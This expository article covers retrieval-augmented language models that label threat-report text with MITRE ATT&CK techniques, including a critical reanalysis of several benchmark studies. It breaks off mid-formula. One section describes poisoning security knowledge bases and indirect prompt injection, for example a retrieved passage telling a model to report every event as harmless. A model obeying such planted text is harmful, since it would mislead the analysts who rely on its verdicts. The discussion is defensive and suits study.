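# Grounding language models in security knowledge bases, and the risk of poisoned retrieval stores

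## How a language model is given a security knowledge base

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds relevant texts in an outside collection, called the knowledge base, and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. In computer security, the knowledge base typically holds descriptions of attack methods, records of known software flaws, and cyber threat intelligence (CTI), meaning reports and data feeds about attackers, their tools and their infrastructure. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced RAG in 2020 to curb hallucination, the plausible but false answers that a model gives when a question goes beyond what it learned in training.

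A common use of such a system is classification. An analyst has a sentence from a threat report, or a line from a log, and wants the right label for it from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The label is useful because catalogue entries list ways to detect the behaviour and limit the damage, and because two teams that use the same label know they are discussing the same thing. The analyst can ask a model without supplying any retrieved text, which is prompting alone, and the answer then depends on what the model learned in training. Or the analyst can supply the relevant catalogue entries along with the question.

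### The catalogue and its labels

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to record how intruders behave inside Windows enterprise networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses credential theft to explain the four levels of ATT&CK's hierarchy. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as getting credentials. A technique is how the attacker pursues that goal, such as dumping credentials, which means copying them from the places where the operating system keeps them. A sub-technique is narrower, such as dumping them from LSA Secrets, a protected storage area in Windows. A procedure is a specific implementation observed in a real attack, such as using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into lsass.exe, the Windows process that handles logins, and scrape credentials from its memory.

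That procedure is hard for a classifier to label because MITRE finds three behaviours in it (PowerShell, Process Injection, and credential dumping from LSASS). One sentence in a report can therefore have three correct labels, and a system that returns only the most obvious one is partly wrong.

The current release, version 20, dates from 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month gives these counts for the three domains of the catalogue:

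| Domain | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| Industrial control systems | 12 | 78 | 26 |

A sentence about an attack on a company's network can be labelled with any of 706 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April 2026, that month's release split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Older studies therefore use 14 Enterprise tactics, while the current catalogue has 15, and a model whose training ended before April 2026 learned a tactic that Enterprise ATT&CK no longer contains. Loading a new release into a knowledge base costs much less than retraining a model, which is a good part of RAG's appeal to security teams.

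Security knowledge bases often draw on two other public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, which lets professionals make sure they are discussing the same issue (CVE Program, *About CVE*). CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, such as CWE-798, where a developer writes a password into a product's source code and administrators cannot change it (MITRE, *New to CWE*). ATT&CK techniques, by contrast, describe what attackers do. CWE is much smaller than CVE. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), while the dataset behind MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) held 39,080 CVE records.

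### From query to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the source texts into chunks. Mu and colleagues note that very large chunks can scatter the model's attention and hide the central idea, while very small ones can break up the sense of the text. An ATT&CK technique definition, the description at the top of each technique's page, can often fit in one chunk because it is usually a few paragraphs on one subject. A long threat report has to be split, and a bad split can separate a tool's name from the sentence about what the tool did.

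An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together. The program saves the chunks and their embeddings in a vector store, a database that returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into an embedding too, and the retriever, the component that searches the store, compares it with the saved ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers if one pictures them as arrows:

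cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction, a · b, is the sum of the products of matching entries, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the example below uses two. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles both the top and the bottom, so the similarity stays at 0.96 because it depends only on direction. The highest possible value is 1, for arrows that point the same way.

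A high score means that two texts are about the same thing, not that they agree, let alone that either is true. A statement and its denial can easily get a high score because they share a subject and most of their words.

The retriever keeps the top-k, the k texts that rank highest for the query. Mu and colleagues describe an extra stage in which a second model, a reranker, compares the query with each candidate more closely and reorders the list before the final selection. The system's builder chooses k. With too small a k, the right definition may rank just below the cutoff, while too large a k fills the prompt with text that has little to do with the question.

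The program then joins the retrieved texts to the question, and the model generates an answer:

y = LLM(q + C)

Here q is the query, C is the retrieved text, y is the answer, and the plus sign means that the program places one text after the other. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write this as y = G(q′), with q′ = (q, D_q), where G is the model and D_q is the set of top-k documents. For prompting alone, the formula is y = LLM(q). Researchers can measure what retrieval adds by running both versions on the same questions, as in a test of GPT-3.5 on 9,532 attack descriptions.

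### A worked example

In this example, the store holds three technique definitions from ATT&CK, and the query is "After reaching the server, the intruders ran a tool that copied account credentials out of memory." The query is invented but resembles real entries. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017) includes a procedure example in which Mustang Panda, a cyberespionage group, used a tool named Hdump to dump credentials from memory. The similarities below are also invented, and k is 2.

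| Technique definition in the store | Cosine similarity (invented) | In the top 2? |
|---|---|---|
| OS Credential Dumping | 0.82 | Yes |
| Credentials from Password Stores | 0.71 | Yes |
| Phishing | 0.35 | No |

With the definitions condensed, the assembled prompt looks like this:

```
Which ATT&CK technique does the sentence below describe?
Use the reference texts. Answer with one name and ID.

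Sentence: After reaching the server, the intruders ran a tool
that copied account credentials out of memory.

Reference text 1: OS Credential Dumping (T1003)
The attacker takes logins and passwords, as hashes or in clear text, from the operating system's caches, memory or structures.

Reference text 2: Credentials from Password Stores (T1555)
The attacker looks for passwords in the usual places where a
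system or application saves them, such as a password manager.
```

The right answer is T1003, because the credentials came from memory, but the runner-up is close enough that an analyst could hesitate over it. The malware MgBot appears on both pages. MITRE lists it under OS Credential Dumping for capturing credentials from process memory, and MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020) lists it for stealing saved credentials from the email programs Outlook and Foxmail. The second page also describes a group called MuddyWater as having "performed credential dumping". Both definitions end with nearly the same remark, that an attacker can use the credentials to move on to other machines. The prompt contains both texts, so it includes the distinction that settles the case, which is where the passwords were.

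With k = 1, the system would still have had the right definition here, but a slightly different wording of the query might have reversed the top two results and left that definition out of the prompt. With k = 3, the prompt would also have contained the definition in MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), which would only have added length. That definition belongs to the tactic Initial Access and concerns deceptive messages that get an attacker into a system.

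This works because the store is clean. The prompt includes an instruction to use the reference texts, but no information about who wrote them or whether anyone checked them. Each text therefore becomes effective ground truth, meaning that the system treats it as fact when it answers, whether or not it is true. If somebody had altered the first definition to assign copying from memory to another technique, the text would still have been about credentials and memory, so its similarity to the query would hardly have changed. The model would quite possibly have given the altered answer. Mu and colleagues call this weakness the generator's "over-trust" in its context.

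### Precision, recall and the F1 score

Researchers test such a system by comparing its labels with those of human experts. Suppose an expert finds five techniques in a report, and the system gives four labels, three of which are right.

Precision is the share of given labels that are right: 3/4 = 0.75.

Recall is the share of right labels that are given: 3/5 = 0.60.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

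F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system can't score well by raising only one of them. A system that attached all 227 Enterprise techniques to the report would have perfect recall, since the five right ones would be among them, but its precision would be 5/227, or about 0.02. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 0.51, but their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.04.

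Researchers may pool all the labels in a test set and compute one F1 score, or compute a score for each technique and average those. The choice matters when some techniques are rare. Failing on every rare technique lowers the pooled score only slightly, but the average gives each rare technique as much weight as a common one.

An F1 score does not account for which mistakes matter to an attacker. If a tampered store causes one wrong verdict in ten thousand, the score barely changes, even if that verdict concerned the attacker's own intrusion. Studies of poisoning therefore also need to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

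### Store poisoning, training-data poisoning and prompt injection

Store poisoning means adding or altering texts in a knowledge base so that a system retrieving them gives the answer an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. PoisonedRAG, the best-known example, plants a few passages that both rank high for a chosen question and point to the wanted answer. In most settings, the attacker has to guess how people will phrase that question. Predicting the query is easier in intrusion detection, because the attacker's own actions produce the log line that becomes the query.

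In training-data poisoning, the attacker gets harmful text into the model's training data and so changes the model itself. Every system that uses the model then has the fault, including systems with no knowledge base. A poisoned model needs retraining or replacement, whereas a team that finds a poisoned definition in its store can delete it, and later prompts will no longer contain it. Replacing the model does not fix a poisoned store, because the new model will receive the same false text.

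Indirect prompt injection puts commands in text that the model retrieves. An injected passage might tell the model to report every event as harmless, whatever the evidence. A poisoned definition might instead make a false claim, such as that copying credentials from memory is routine maintenance, and a filter that looks for commands will find none in it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting injected prompts can reduce the harm once a text has reached the model, but does not by itself keep poisoned texts out of the collection. Some attacks, such as Phantom and ConfusedPilot, combine poisoning with injection by planting documents that contain commands. The survey classifies these two as poisoning because the attacker acts first on the store.

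Of the 64 papers in their survey that are mainly about attacks, 42 cover poisoning the knowledge base before retrieval. Of the 56 mainly about defences, only 4 deal chiefly with that stage, by checking what goes into the store, tracking its origin or repairing it. The gap is somewhat narrower than these figures suggest, because the survey counts each paper only once, under its main category, and many of the other defences try to catch poisoned text later, during retrieval or generation. But those later defences often rely on poisoned text looking odd, and Xu and colleagues find that newer attacks use fluent text that fits in with its surroundings.

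### Who can write to a security store

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can inspect the model's internals and by how much they know about its data. An outsider with no access to the internals and no knowledge of the data may still be able to get a text into the store if it takes in public material.

Public feeds are the widest route into a knowledge base. Arzanipour and colleagues name Wikipedia and Reddit among the public sources, and a security team would add vendors' blogs, threat reports and vulnerability records. A feed's exposure depends on who reviews the text before it reaches the store. Outsiders can propose entries for ATT&CK, but MITRE's staff distil the material from public reports before they publish it. The CVE Program spreads the work much more widely, across over 400 partner organisations in 40 countries with authority to assign CVE numbers. When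 a script copies blog posts straight into a vector store, nobody reviews them on the way in.

Shared repositories hold material contributed by several teams or organisations, such as detection rules, incident write-ups or sample code. Any contributor's account can give an attacker access, so the store is about as safe as its least careful contributor. Xu and colleagues list attacks of this sort on programming assistants, in which poisoned examples, documentation or software dependencies steer the code a model writes.

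Insiders have permission to edit the store as part of their job. An employee with a grudge can misuse that permission, and so can an intruder who has stolen an employee's password, perhaps with the technique in the worked example. In the store's logs, the two cases may look just like each other and much like ordinary maintenance.

Automatic enrichment is the route into the knowledge base that teams are most likely to overlook, because no person writes the entries. Software looks up an internet address in an outside service and appends the result to a record, or a model summarises a closed incident and saves the summary for later use. This is routine and useful, and MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* mentions data enrichment as a way to improve CVE records. But an incident log contains strings that the intruder chose, such as file names, and these can pass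 through the summary into the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues describe similar attacks on the saved memory of AI agents, in which planted records affect what the agent later retrieves and does.

Enrichment can also erase provenance, the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and how it entered the store. When a summary replaces its sources, readers may be unable to tell which sentences came from a trusted report and which came from the intruder's own file names. Machine drafting does not have to erase this record. On its 2026 news page, the CWE Program credits AI-assisted drafting with part of the work on CWE-1461, a new hardware weakness, and names the 26 members of the working group behind the entry.

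## GPT-3.5 on 9,532 attack descriptions, with and without retrieval

*Advancing TTP Analysis* (Fayyazi, Taghdimi and Yang, 2024) reports an early direct comparison of prompting alone and RAG for analyzing tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to identify the tactics behind 9,532 one-sentence attack descriptions, once without retrieved text and once with pages from ATT&CK in the prompt. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and been tried on similar work, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The breakdown is still useful because the researchers scored the cases where retrieval found the right page separately from the cases where it missed.

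### The task and the two prompts

The team took the descriptions from the procedure examples on the technique pages of ATT&CK's Enterprise catalogue, version 14.1. They dropped every sentence that contained the name of a tactic, since the model could have copied the name instead of working out the answer. This left 9,532 procedures with a total of 10,952 tactic labels.

Even people find the labels hard to guess. In one example, a group called Threat Group-3390 hijacked the order in which Windows searches for DLLs (shared code libraries) so that the system would load the group's own code. ATT&CK lists three tactics for this technique: Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion and Persistence. Fayyazi and colleagues concede that an analyst could argue for a fourth, Execution. ATT&CK assigns tactics to techniques rather than to individual procedures, so the correct labels for a procedure are all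 those MITRE lists for its technique, even if the attackers wanted only one of the three.

The prompt without retrieval told the model it was a cybersecurity expert, gave it the procedure, and asked which ATT&CK tactics an attacker would achieve with it. The last line asked for only the tactics the model was certain about. The retrieval prompt used the same question and last line, but added the retrieved text and an instruction to consider it. The retrieved text was always labeled "Relevant Context", whether or not it was relevant. The team then searched each answer for the names of the 14 tactics, and estimates that also counting synonyms would have changed the results by about 1%.

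For comparison, the team also fine-tuned SecureBERT, a much smaller model that other researchers had already adapted to security text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples, in this case 639 ATT&CK descriptions of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. These examples included none of the 9,532 test sentences.

### Three neighbours, three pages, three chunks

Retrieval had two steps. First, FAISS, a similarity-search library from Meta, found the three procedures in the dataset that most resembled the one-sentence description under test. Each procedure belongs to a technique with its own web page, so this step returned up to three pages. Second, a program split those pages into 8,000-character chunks with a 500-character overlap and put the three chunks closest to the question into the prompt, which added up to 24,000 characters of reference text.

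The team retrieved text through similar procedures to imitate an analyst with a new attack that the catalogue doesn't yet contain. As a best case, they also ran a version that retrieved text only from the exact page of the procedure under test.

Fayyazi and colleagues computed an F1 score for each description and averaged the scores, so a description with three labels counts the same as a description with one.

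| System | Descriptions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBERT, fine-tuned | 9,532 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5, prompting alone | 9,532 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, pages of similar procedures | 9,532 | 0.68 |
| – own page among them | 4,115 | 0.88 |
| – own page not among them | 5,417 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, exact page | 9,532 | 0.95 |

The score of 0.60 somewhat overstates how well GPT-3.5 did across the tactics. Discovery (looking around inside a network) and Defense Evasion supply 46% of all the labels, and GPT-3.5 scored highest on these two, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.66. A plain average over the 14 tactics would be about 0.43. On Resource Development, which covers what attackers buy or build before an attack, GPT-3.5 scored 0.00 without retrieval.

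### Two results inside the 0.68

Retrieval with similar procedures raised the average from 0.60 to 0.68, which looks like a modest and fairly reliable gain. But the 0.68 combines two very different results. A procedure counts as matched if at least one of the three similar procedures came from its own technique's page. Weighting each group by its size recovers the overall score:

(4,115 × 0.88 + 5,417 × 0.52) / 9,532 = (3,621 + 2,817) / 9,532 ≈ 0.68

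More generally, if m is the share of queries for which the system finds the right page, the average is about

F1 ≈ 0.88m + 0.52(1 − m)

In this test m was 43%. The formula gives 0.60, the score for prompting alone, when m is about 22%. This break-even point is rough, since it assumes that the scores within each group would stay the same as m changed, but it shows how much the overall score depends on the retriever. Every query in this test was itself one of ATT&CK's examples, so a security team whose incidents are worded very differently from those examples could easily have a lower m.

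SecureBERT, a small fine-tuned model, scored 0.54 over all the descriptions, about the same as GPT-3.5's 0.52 on the unmatched ones. GPT-3.5's advantage over SecureBERT therefore came largely from the cases where its prompt included the right page.

### Reading the answer off the page

GPT-3.5's 0.95 with the exact page largely measures whether it can find a label in a long text and copy it. It usually could, but it scored only 0.65 on Exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and 0.84 on Collection and Impact. Fayyazi and colleagues had removed tactic names from the test sentences to prevent shortcuts, but they note that the technique pages include those names, so retrieving the page put them back. Someone must also already know the technique to supply its exact page.

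Researchers call this answer leakage, and it affects the 0.88 as well. A matched page contains the tactic's name and is also the source of the test sentence, so the retrieved chunks could include that sentence alongside the other examples of its technique.

This is partly what a security team wants from retrieval. Most new incidents involve known techniques, and the analyst gets the right label even if the model only reads the tactic off the technique's page. But that page wouldn't normally already describe her own incident. A fairer test would delete the test sentence from its page before the program cut the page into chunks, and keep the definition and the tactic. The matched score would probably fall, though perhaps not by much, since the other examples on the page are so similar. Even this test would measure how well the system looks things up, and would reveal little about how well GPT-3.5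 interprets an attack, which is what the study set out to measure.

### Is the wrong page worse than no page?

Fayyazi and colleagues also claim that GPT-3.5 does worse with "distracting" context than with its own knowledge alone. Their evidence is that it scored 0.60 with prompting alone and 0.52 on the unmatched procedures. But the 0.60 covers all 9,532 descriptions, while the 0.52 covers only the 5,417 for which retrieval missed. If none of a description's three nearest neighbours comes from its own page, the description is probably unusual, and the model might have done badly on it even without retrieved text.

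The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose the wrong pages did no harm or good, so that the unmatched group would also have scored 0.52 with prompting alone. For the overall score to be 0.60, the matched group would have needed

(9,532 × 0.60 − 5,417 × 0.52) / 4,115 ≈ 0.71

So the harm disappears only if the matched descriptions were easier by about 0.19. Their mix of tactics was slightly easier. Discovery, GPT-3.5's best tactic, makes up 24% of the matched labels and 19% of the unmatched ones, while Resource Development, its worst, has twice the share in the unmatched group. Weighting each tactic's score for prompting alone by how often the tactic occurs gives about 0.60 for the matched group and about 0.57 for the unmatched group, so the mix of tactics explains less than 0.04 of the 0.19. The rest would have to come from harder sentences within the same tactic in the unmatched group.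 That is possible, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence of harm.

The scores for individual tactics also suggest that "distracting" is too simple a description. With unmatched procedures, GPT-3.5 scored lower than with prompting alone on ten tactics, including Discovery, which fell from 0.86 to 0.74. It scored higher on the other four, including Resource Development, which rose from 0.00 to 0.42, and Reconnaissance, which rose from 0.21 to 0.41. A page about a neighbouring technique often belongs to the same tactic, so it can contain the right label even though it is the wrong page.

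*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides context into golden (it contains the answer), counterfactual (it asserts a competing answer), related (it gives the same kind of fact about something else), irrelevant (it is a sensible statement from an unrelated field) and random. In the paper's running example, putting a true statement about France's capital before "The capital of Germany is" raised the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.8, while "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1. By these definitions, most of the wrong pages in the GPT-3.5 test were related and some were in effect golden, so the 0.52 is weak evidence about irrelevant text in the strict sense.

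### The missing control

GPT-3.5 had already answered all 9,532 descriptions without retrieval, so the authors could have settled their claim just by averaging those scores over the 5,417 unmatched descriptions and comparing the result with the 0.52. If the average was above 0.52, the wrong pages did harm.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the exact version the team used, and by November it no longer listed the model among those awaiting shutdown. If the model's original answers no longer exist, nobody can simply repeat the test. The labels are also out of date, since MITRE has split the most common one, Defense Evasion.

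If the wrong pages did harm, a second control would show why. Adding 24,000 characters to a prompt might hurt through length alone. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), which tests small models on Bangladeshi law, controls for length by giving the models irrelevant sections of law about as long as the retrieved ones (a median of 2,000 characters, compared with 2,002). The first version of that control was only a quarter as long, and the researchers rebuilt it. For ATT&CK, the equivalent would be three chunks from pages that belong to none of the procedure's tactics.

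### Other evidence on honest but unhelpful text

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, ran the kind of paired comparison that the GPT-3.5 study lacks. He put 1,000 general-knowledge questions to small models, first without retrieval, and used the answers to sort the questions into those each model knew and those it didn't. He then asked the same questions again with retrieved passages. Ordinary retrieval seldom found a passage with the answer in it. The largest model in the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, kept only 48.8% of the answers it had known, and got 8.0% of the others right. It had known 18.5% of the questions, so the net change was

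0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 percentage points

Even when Pandey guaranteed that the passage contained the answer, the model got 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and the net gain was only 4.2 points. The method partly explains these losses. Known questions start at 100% by definition, so changing the prompt can only lower the score. Pandey also counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, which penalises longer wording. The first problem affects the net figures less, and they still show that retrieval does slightly more harm than good when it usually fails to find the answer.

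The same trade may have occurred in the GPT-3.5 test, where the unmatched group did worse on Discovery, which the model knew well, and better on Resource Development, which it didn't. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark that also measures how confident models are, strong prior knowledge seemed to protect the model instead. The test added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that the system had retrieved. Accuracy fell sharply for most methods on two tasks but held up on a third, the one the model already did well without retrieval.

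Instructions also affect how a model uses retrieved text. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true passages on other subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it was right 83.7% of the time, against 77.6% with properly retrieved text. The test had only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places, and the 83.7% isn't strictly comparable because the instruction was different. But the refusals show that a model can fail to give an answer it has when the prompt restricts it to the text. The GPT-3.5 prompt was looser, telling the model only to consider the context. But loosening the prompt may not be enough. When Pandey told a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%, hardly better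 than the 12.0% with the strict wording and well below the 19.5% without retrieval.

In five open models, Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage from irrelevant text to about ten attention heads per model, components that carry information from one position in the prompt to another. Blocking those heads from using the extra text restored an average of 57% of the lost accuracy over four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of golden context. The harm is therefore hard to explain as an accident of which questions the researchers picked, at least in models of this size.

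The evidence is thinner for larger models. In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-4.1 mini was right 71.8% of the time when retrieval succeeded and 38.4% when it failed. These figures have the same weakness as the 0.88 and the 0.52, because retrieval failed more often on questions that were about recent events or needed several steps, and those are hard regardless of retrieval.

A system can also search again when its first results look wrong. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on chemistry questions that require a chain of facts. The models scored up to 25.6 percentage points higher when they alternated between searching and reasoning than when they received all the correct passages at once. Labelling one sentence rarely requires such a chain, but a second search could still succeed for some of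 the 57% of procedures where the first search failed.

All of this concerns honest text that happens not to help, which is a milder problem than the deliberately false passages of PoisonedRAG.

### MuddyWater and the surplus labels

Even with the right page, GPT-3.5 tended to give too many tactics. On matched procedures, its average recall was 0.95 and its precision was 0.85. On unmatched ones, its recall was 0.65 and its precision was 0.47, so about half of the tactics it proposed were wrong. SecureBERT's recall and precision were closer together, at 0.54 and 0.55.

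The paper illustrates this with a sentence about the group MuddyWater, which dumped credentials with the tools Mimikatz and ProcDump. The three most similar procedures all described credential dumping, and the retrieved text included a passage on Mimikatz. The correct answer is Credential Access alone, but GPT-3.5 gave Credential Access, Defense Evasion, Discovery and Lateral Movement (moving on to other machines). Its recall is 1/1 and its precision is 1/4, so its F1 score is 0.40.

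Fayyazi and colleagues suspect that hallucination during generation is a major cause of such extra labels. The Lateral Movement label may have a simpler explanation. MITRE's current page on dumping credentials from LSASS memory lists the MuddyWater sentence and all three of its neighbours, and the page's first paragraph mentions Lateral Movement as something attackers do with the credentials afterwards. If the page was much the same in 2023, the model may have copied this later step as a label for the credential dumping itself.

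The team wondered whether asking for ATT&CK tactics by name made the model look for key phrases, so they tried a more generic prompt on 20 procedures, ten matched and ten unmatched. This prompt kept the retrieved text, dropped the line about certainty, and asked only what an attacker would achieve, without mentioning ATT&CK. The researchers judged the answers by hand and found the generic prompt better on precision and recall for the matched procedures and about equal for the unmatched ones. They also found its longer answers more useful to analysts.

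The paper's abstract presents this as a finding that generic prompts tend to predict tactics better, but 20 cases are too few to support that. The paper gives no scores for them, and the researchers who wrote the prompts also interpreted the answers, which left much room for judgement. In the MuddyWater case, they read four tactics into the generic answer: Credential Access, Defense Evasion, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. They treated Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation as later steps instead of errors, and accepted Defense Evasion as an immediate result of the attack although MITRE's label doesn't include it. Under the rule they had applied to the other 9,532 answers, the generic answer would also have had one right label out of four. In the body of the paper, Fayyazi and colleagues do say that the result is preliminary and needs a large, systematic test.

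## Naming attack techniques in threat reports

A security team that knows only the attacker's tactic can't tell which logs to check or which settings to change. ATT&CK gives that advice for each technique. A system that names techniques has to choose among hundreds of labels, whereas GPT-3.5 chose among only 14 tactics in the 2024 test.

### Why prompting alone gets harder

A model scores lower when it has to assign finer labels to the same text. *TechniqueRAG* (Lekssays, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on labelling sentences without retrieved text. On sentences from ATT&CK's procedure examples, GPT-4o's F1 score was 57.04 out of 100 for techniques and 47.91 for sub-techniques. On expert-labelled texts, most of which have several right answers, it scored 25.59 for techniques and 19.77 for sub-techniques.

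Models find this task difficult partly because they have to remember what the codes mean. *RAG-ATT&CK*, a 2025 study by Schuurman at the University of Twente, gave models a list of 50 technique codes without their names and asked them to label sentences from threat reports. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, took T1190 to mean Automated Collection, when it stands for Exploit Public-Facing Application. Of the model's 23,944 labels, 2,223 weren't on the list. Its F1 score, averaged over techniques, was 4.27, and a model almost nine times as large reached only 9.25.

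A model that knows the technique codes still has to distinguish between similar techniques. An email with a malicious link can count as Phishing for Information, Phishing or User Execution, depending on whether the attacker wants information or access and whether the sentence focuses on the victim's click. The task is harder for rare techniques. Lekssays and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 labelled examples are publicly available for more than 550 techniques and sub-techniques, and only 47 of the 203 techniques they analysed had more than 50 training examples.

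### TechniqueRAG step by step

The knowledge base in TechniqueRAG holds passages that annotators have labelled with attack techniques, rather than definitions of the techniques. One passage describes an intruder using a remote login to download and run cryptocurrency-mining scripts, and it has five labels, including Unix Shell and Private Keys. The system works by analogy, showing the model how people labelled similar passages.

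First, Lekssays and colleagues used BM25, an off-the-shelf retriever, to find the 40 entries closest to the new text. BM25 is an old formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The researchers didn't train a retriever because the passages in their data were labeled, but the words justifying each label weren't marked.

Second, a language model (DeepSeek V3, with no extra training) re-ranks the 40 entries. It is instructed to break the text into attack steps, look for behaviour that the text only implies, and match each step to a technique or sub-technique. In one example, malware contacts its operator's server using a custom encoding. The re-ranker matches the contact to Application Layer Protocol and the encoding to Obfuscated Files or Information. The system keeps the three best entries.

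Third, a generator reads the text and those three entries and writes the labels:

y = G(x + (x₁, Y₁) + (x₂, Y₂) + (x₃, Y₃))

Here x is the new text, each xᵢ is a retrieved passage, and Yᵢ is that passage's list of labels. The generator G is Ministral 8B, a small open model that the team fine-tuned on the same labelled examples. During training, they removed the passage being labelled from the store so that the model couldn't copy its labels. They meant the generator to choose only from the labels it was shown, but it sometimes produced sub-technique codes that don't exist, so the limit evidently wasn't strict.

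### What each step adds

The team used three datasets. Each text in Tram, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, has one of 198 labels. Each text in Procedures, from ATT&CK's procedure examples, has one of 488. Nearly every text in Expert has several labels, from a set of 290. The table gives F1 scores for techniques.

| System | Tram | Procedures | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompting alone | 43.35 | 57.04 | 25.59 |
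| GPT-4o, reasoning and self-review, no retrieval | 52.83 | 62.43 | 42.80 |
| BM25 alone | 66.26 | 32.51 | 37.8 (top 3) |
| BM25 and re-ranker, no generator | 63.02 | 85.37 | 51.1 (top 3) |
| Ministral 8B with retrieval, not fine-tuned | 54.60 | 65.34 | 38.81 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 62.16 | 78.82 | 51.30 |
| TechniqueRAG | 74.02 | 91.09 | 50.19 |

On Procedures, most of the 91.09 score comes from re-ranking, which raises BM25's 32.51 to 85.37 before any generator runs. The setting is also favourable because the test sentences and many of the stored examples come from the same catalogue, as in the GPT-3.5 study.

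On Expert, which is closer to an analyst's work, GPT-4o with the same three examples scored slightly higher than TechniqueRAG. Simply returning the re-ranker's top three did about as well as either. TechniqueRAG had higher precision than GPT-4o (75.16 against 47.49) but lower recall (37.67 against 55.76). Lekssays and colleagues explain that most of their training texts had a single label, so the generator rarely gave more than two. An analyst who checks every suggestion might prefer GPT-4o's longer lists, but TechniqueRAG would suit a system that acts on labels without review.

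The comparison with prompting alone also depends on the prompt. Retrieval doubled GPT-4o's score on Expert, from 25.59 to 51.30, but asking the model to reason step by step and review its answer achieved two-thirds of that gain without retrieval, raising the score to 42.80.

Lekssays and colleagues report average F1 scores of 80.76 for TechniqueRAG and 58.11 for GPT-4o with retrieval, but the scores in their table are 71.77 and 64.09, so the advantage is about 8 points instead of 23. On Tram, NCE, a retriever that other researchers trained on security text, outperforms TechniqueRAG with a published score of 84.22.

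### Re-ranking doesn't always help

Re-ranking lowered the score on Tram by about 3 points, and how much it helped elsewhere depended on the instructions. On Procedures, TechniqueRAG's re-ranker scored 85.37, while RankGPT, a general method for ranking search results with a language model, scored 59.37 from the same BM25 results.

Schuurman was similarly disappointed by a small off-the-shelf re-ranker, which reduced the share of right techniques that appeared in the top ten from 80.28% to 74.59%. He attributes the drop to ATT&CK definitions being too alike for a general model to order. All the similarity scores lay between roughly 0.50 and 0.73, even for techniques unrelated to the sentence.

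Adding full definitions to the retrieved text didn't help either. When Schuurman retrieved ten techniques and gave Llama 3.1 8B only their codes and names, its average F1 score rose from 4.27 to 19.47. Some of that gain probably comes from the names, which the prompt without retrieval had left out. When he added the definitions in a later version with a better retriever, the model gave 1,418 labels instead of 37,925, and its recall fell from 65.98% to 4.24%. Llama 3.3 70B still gave labels, but its F1 score fell from 14.71 to 10.85.

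### H-TechniqueRAG chooses the tactic first

One way to shorten the reference text is to rule out most techniques early. Morbiato, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence*, call their system H-TechniqueRAG. It compares the text with descriptions of the 14 tactics and keeps the three closest. Within each of those, it keeps up to 15 techniques with the highest value of

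score = 0.7 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × P(technique | tactic)

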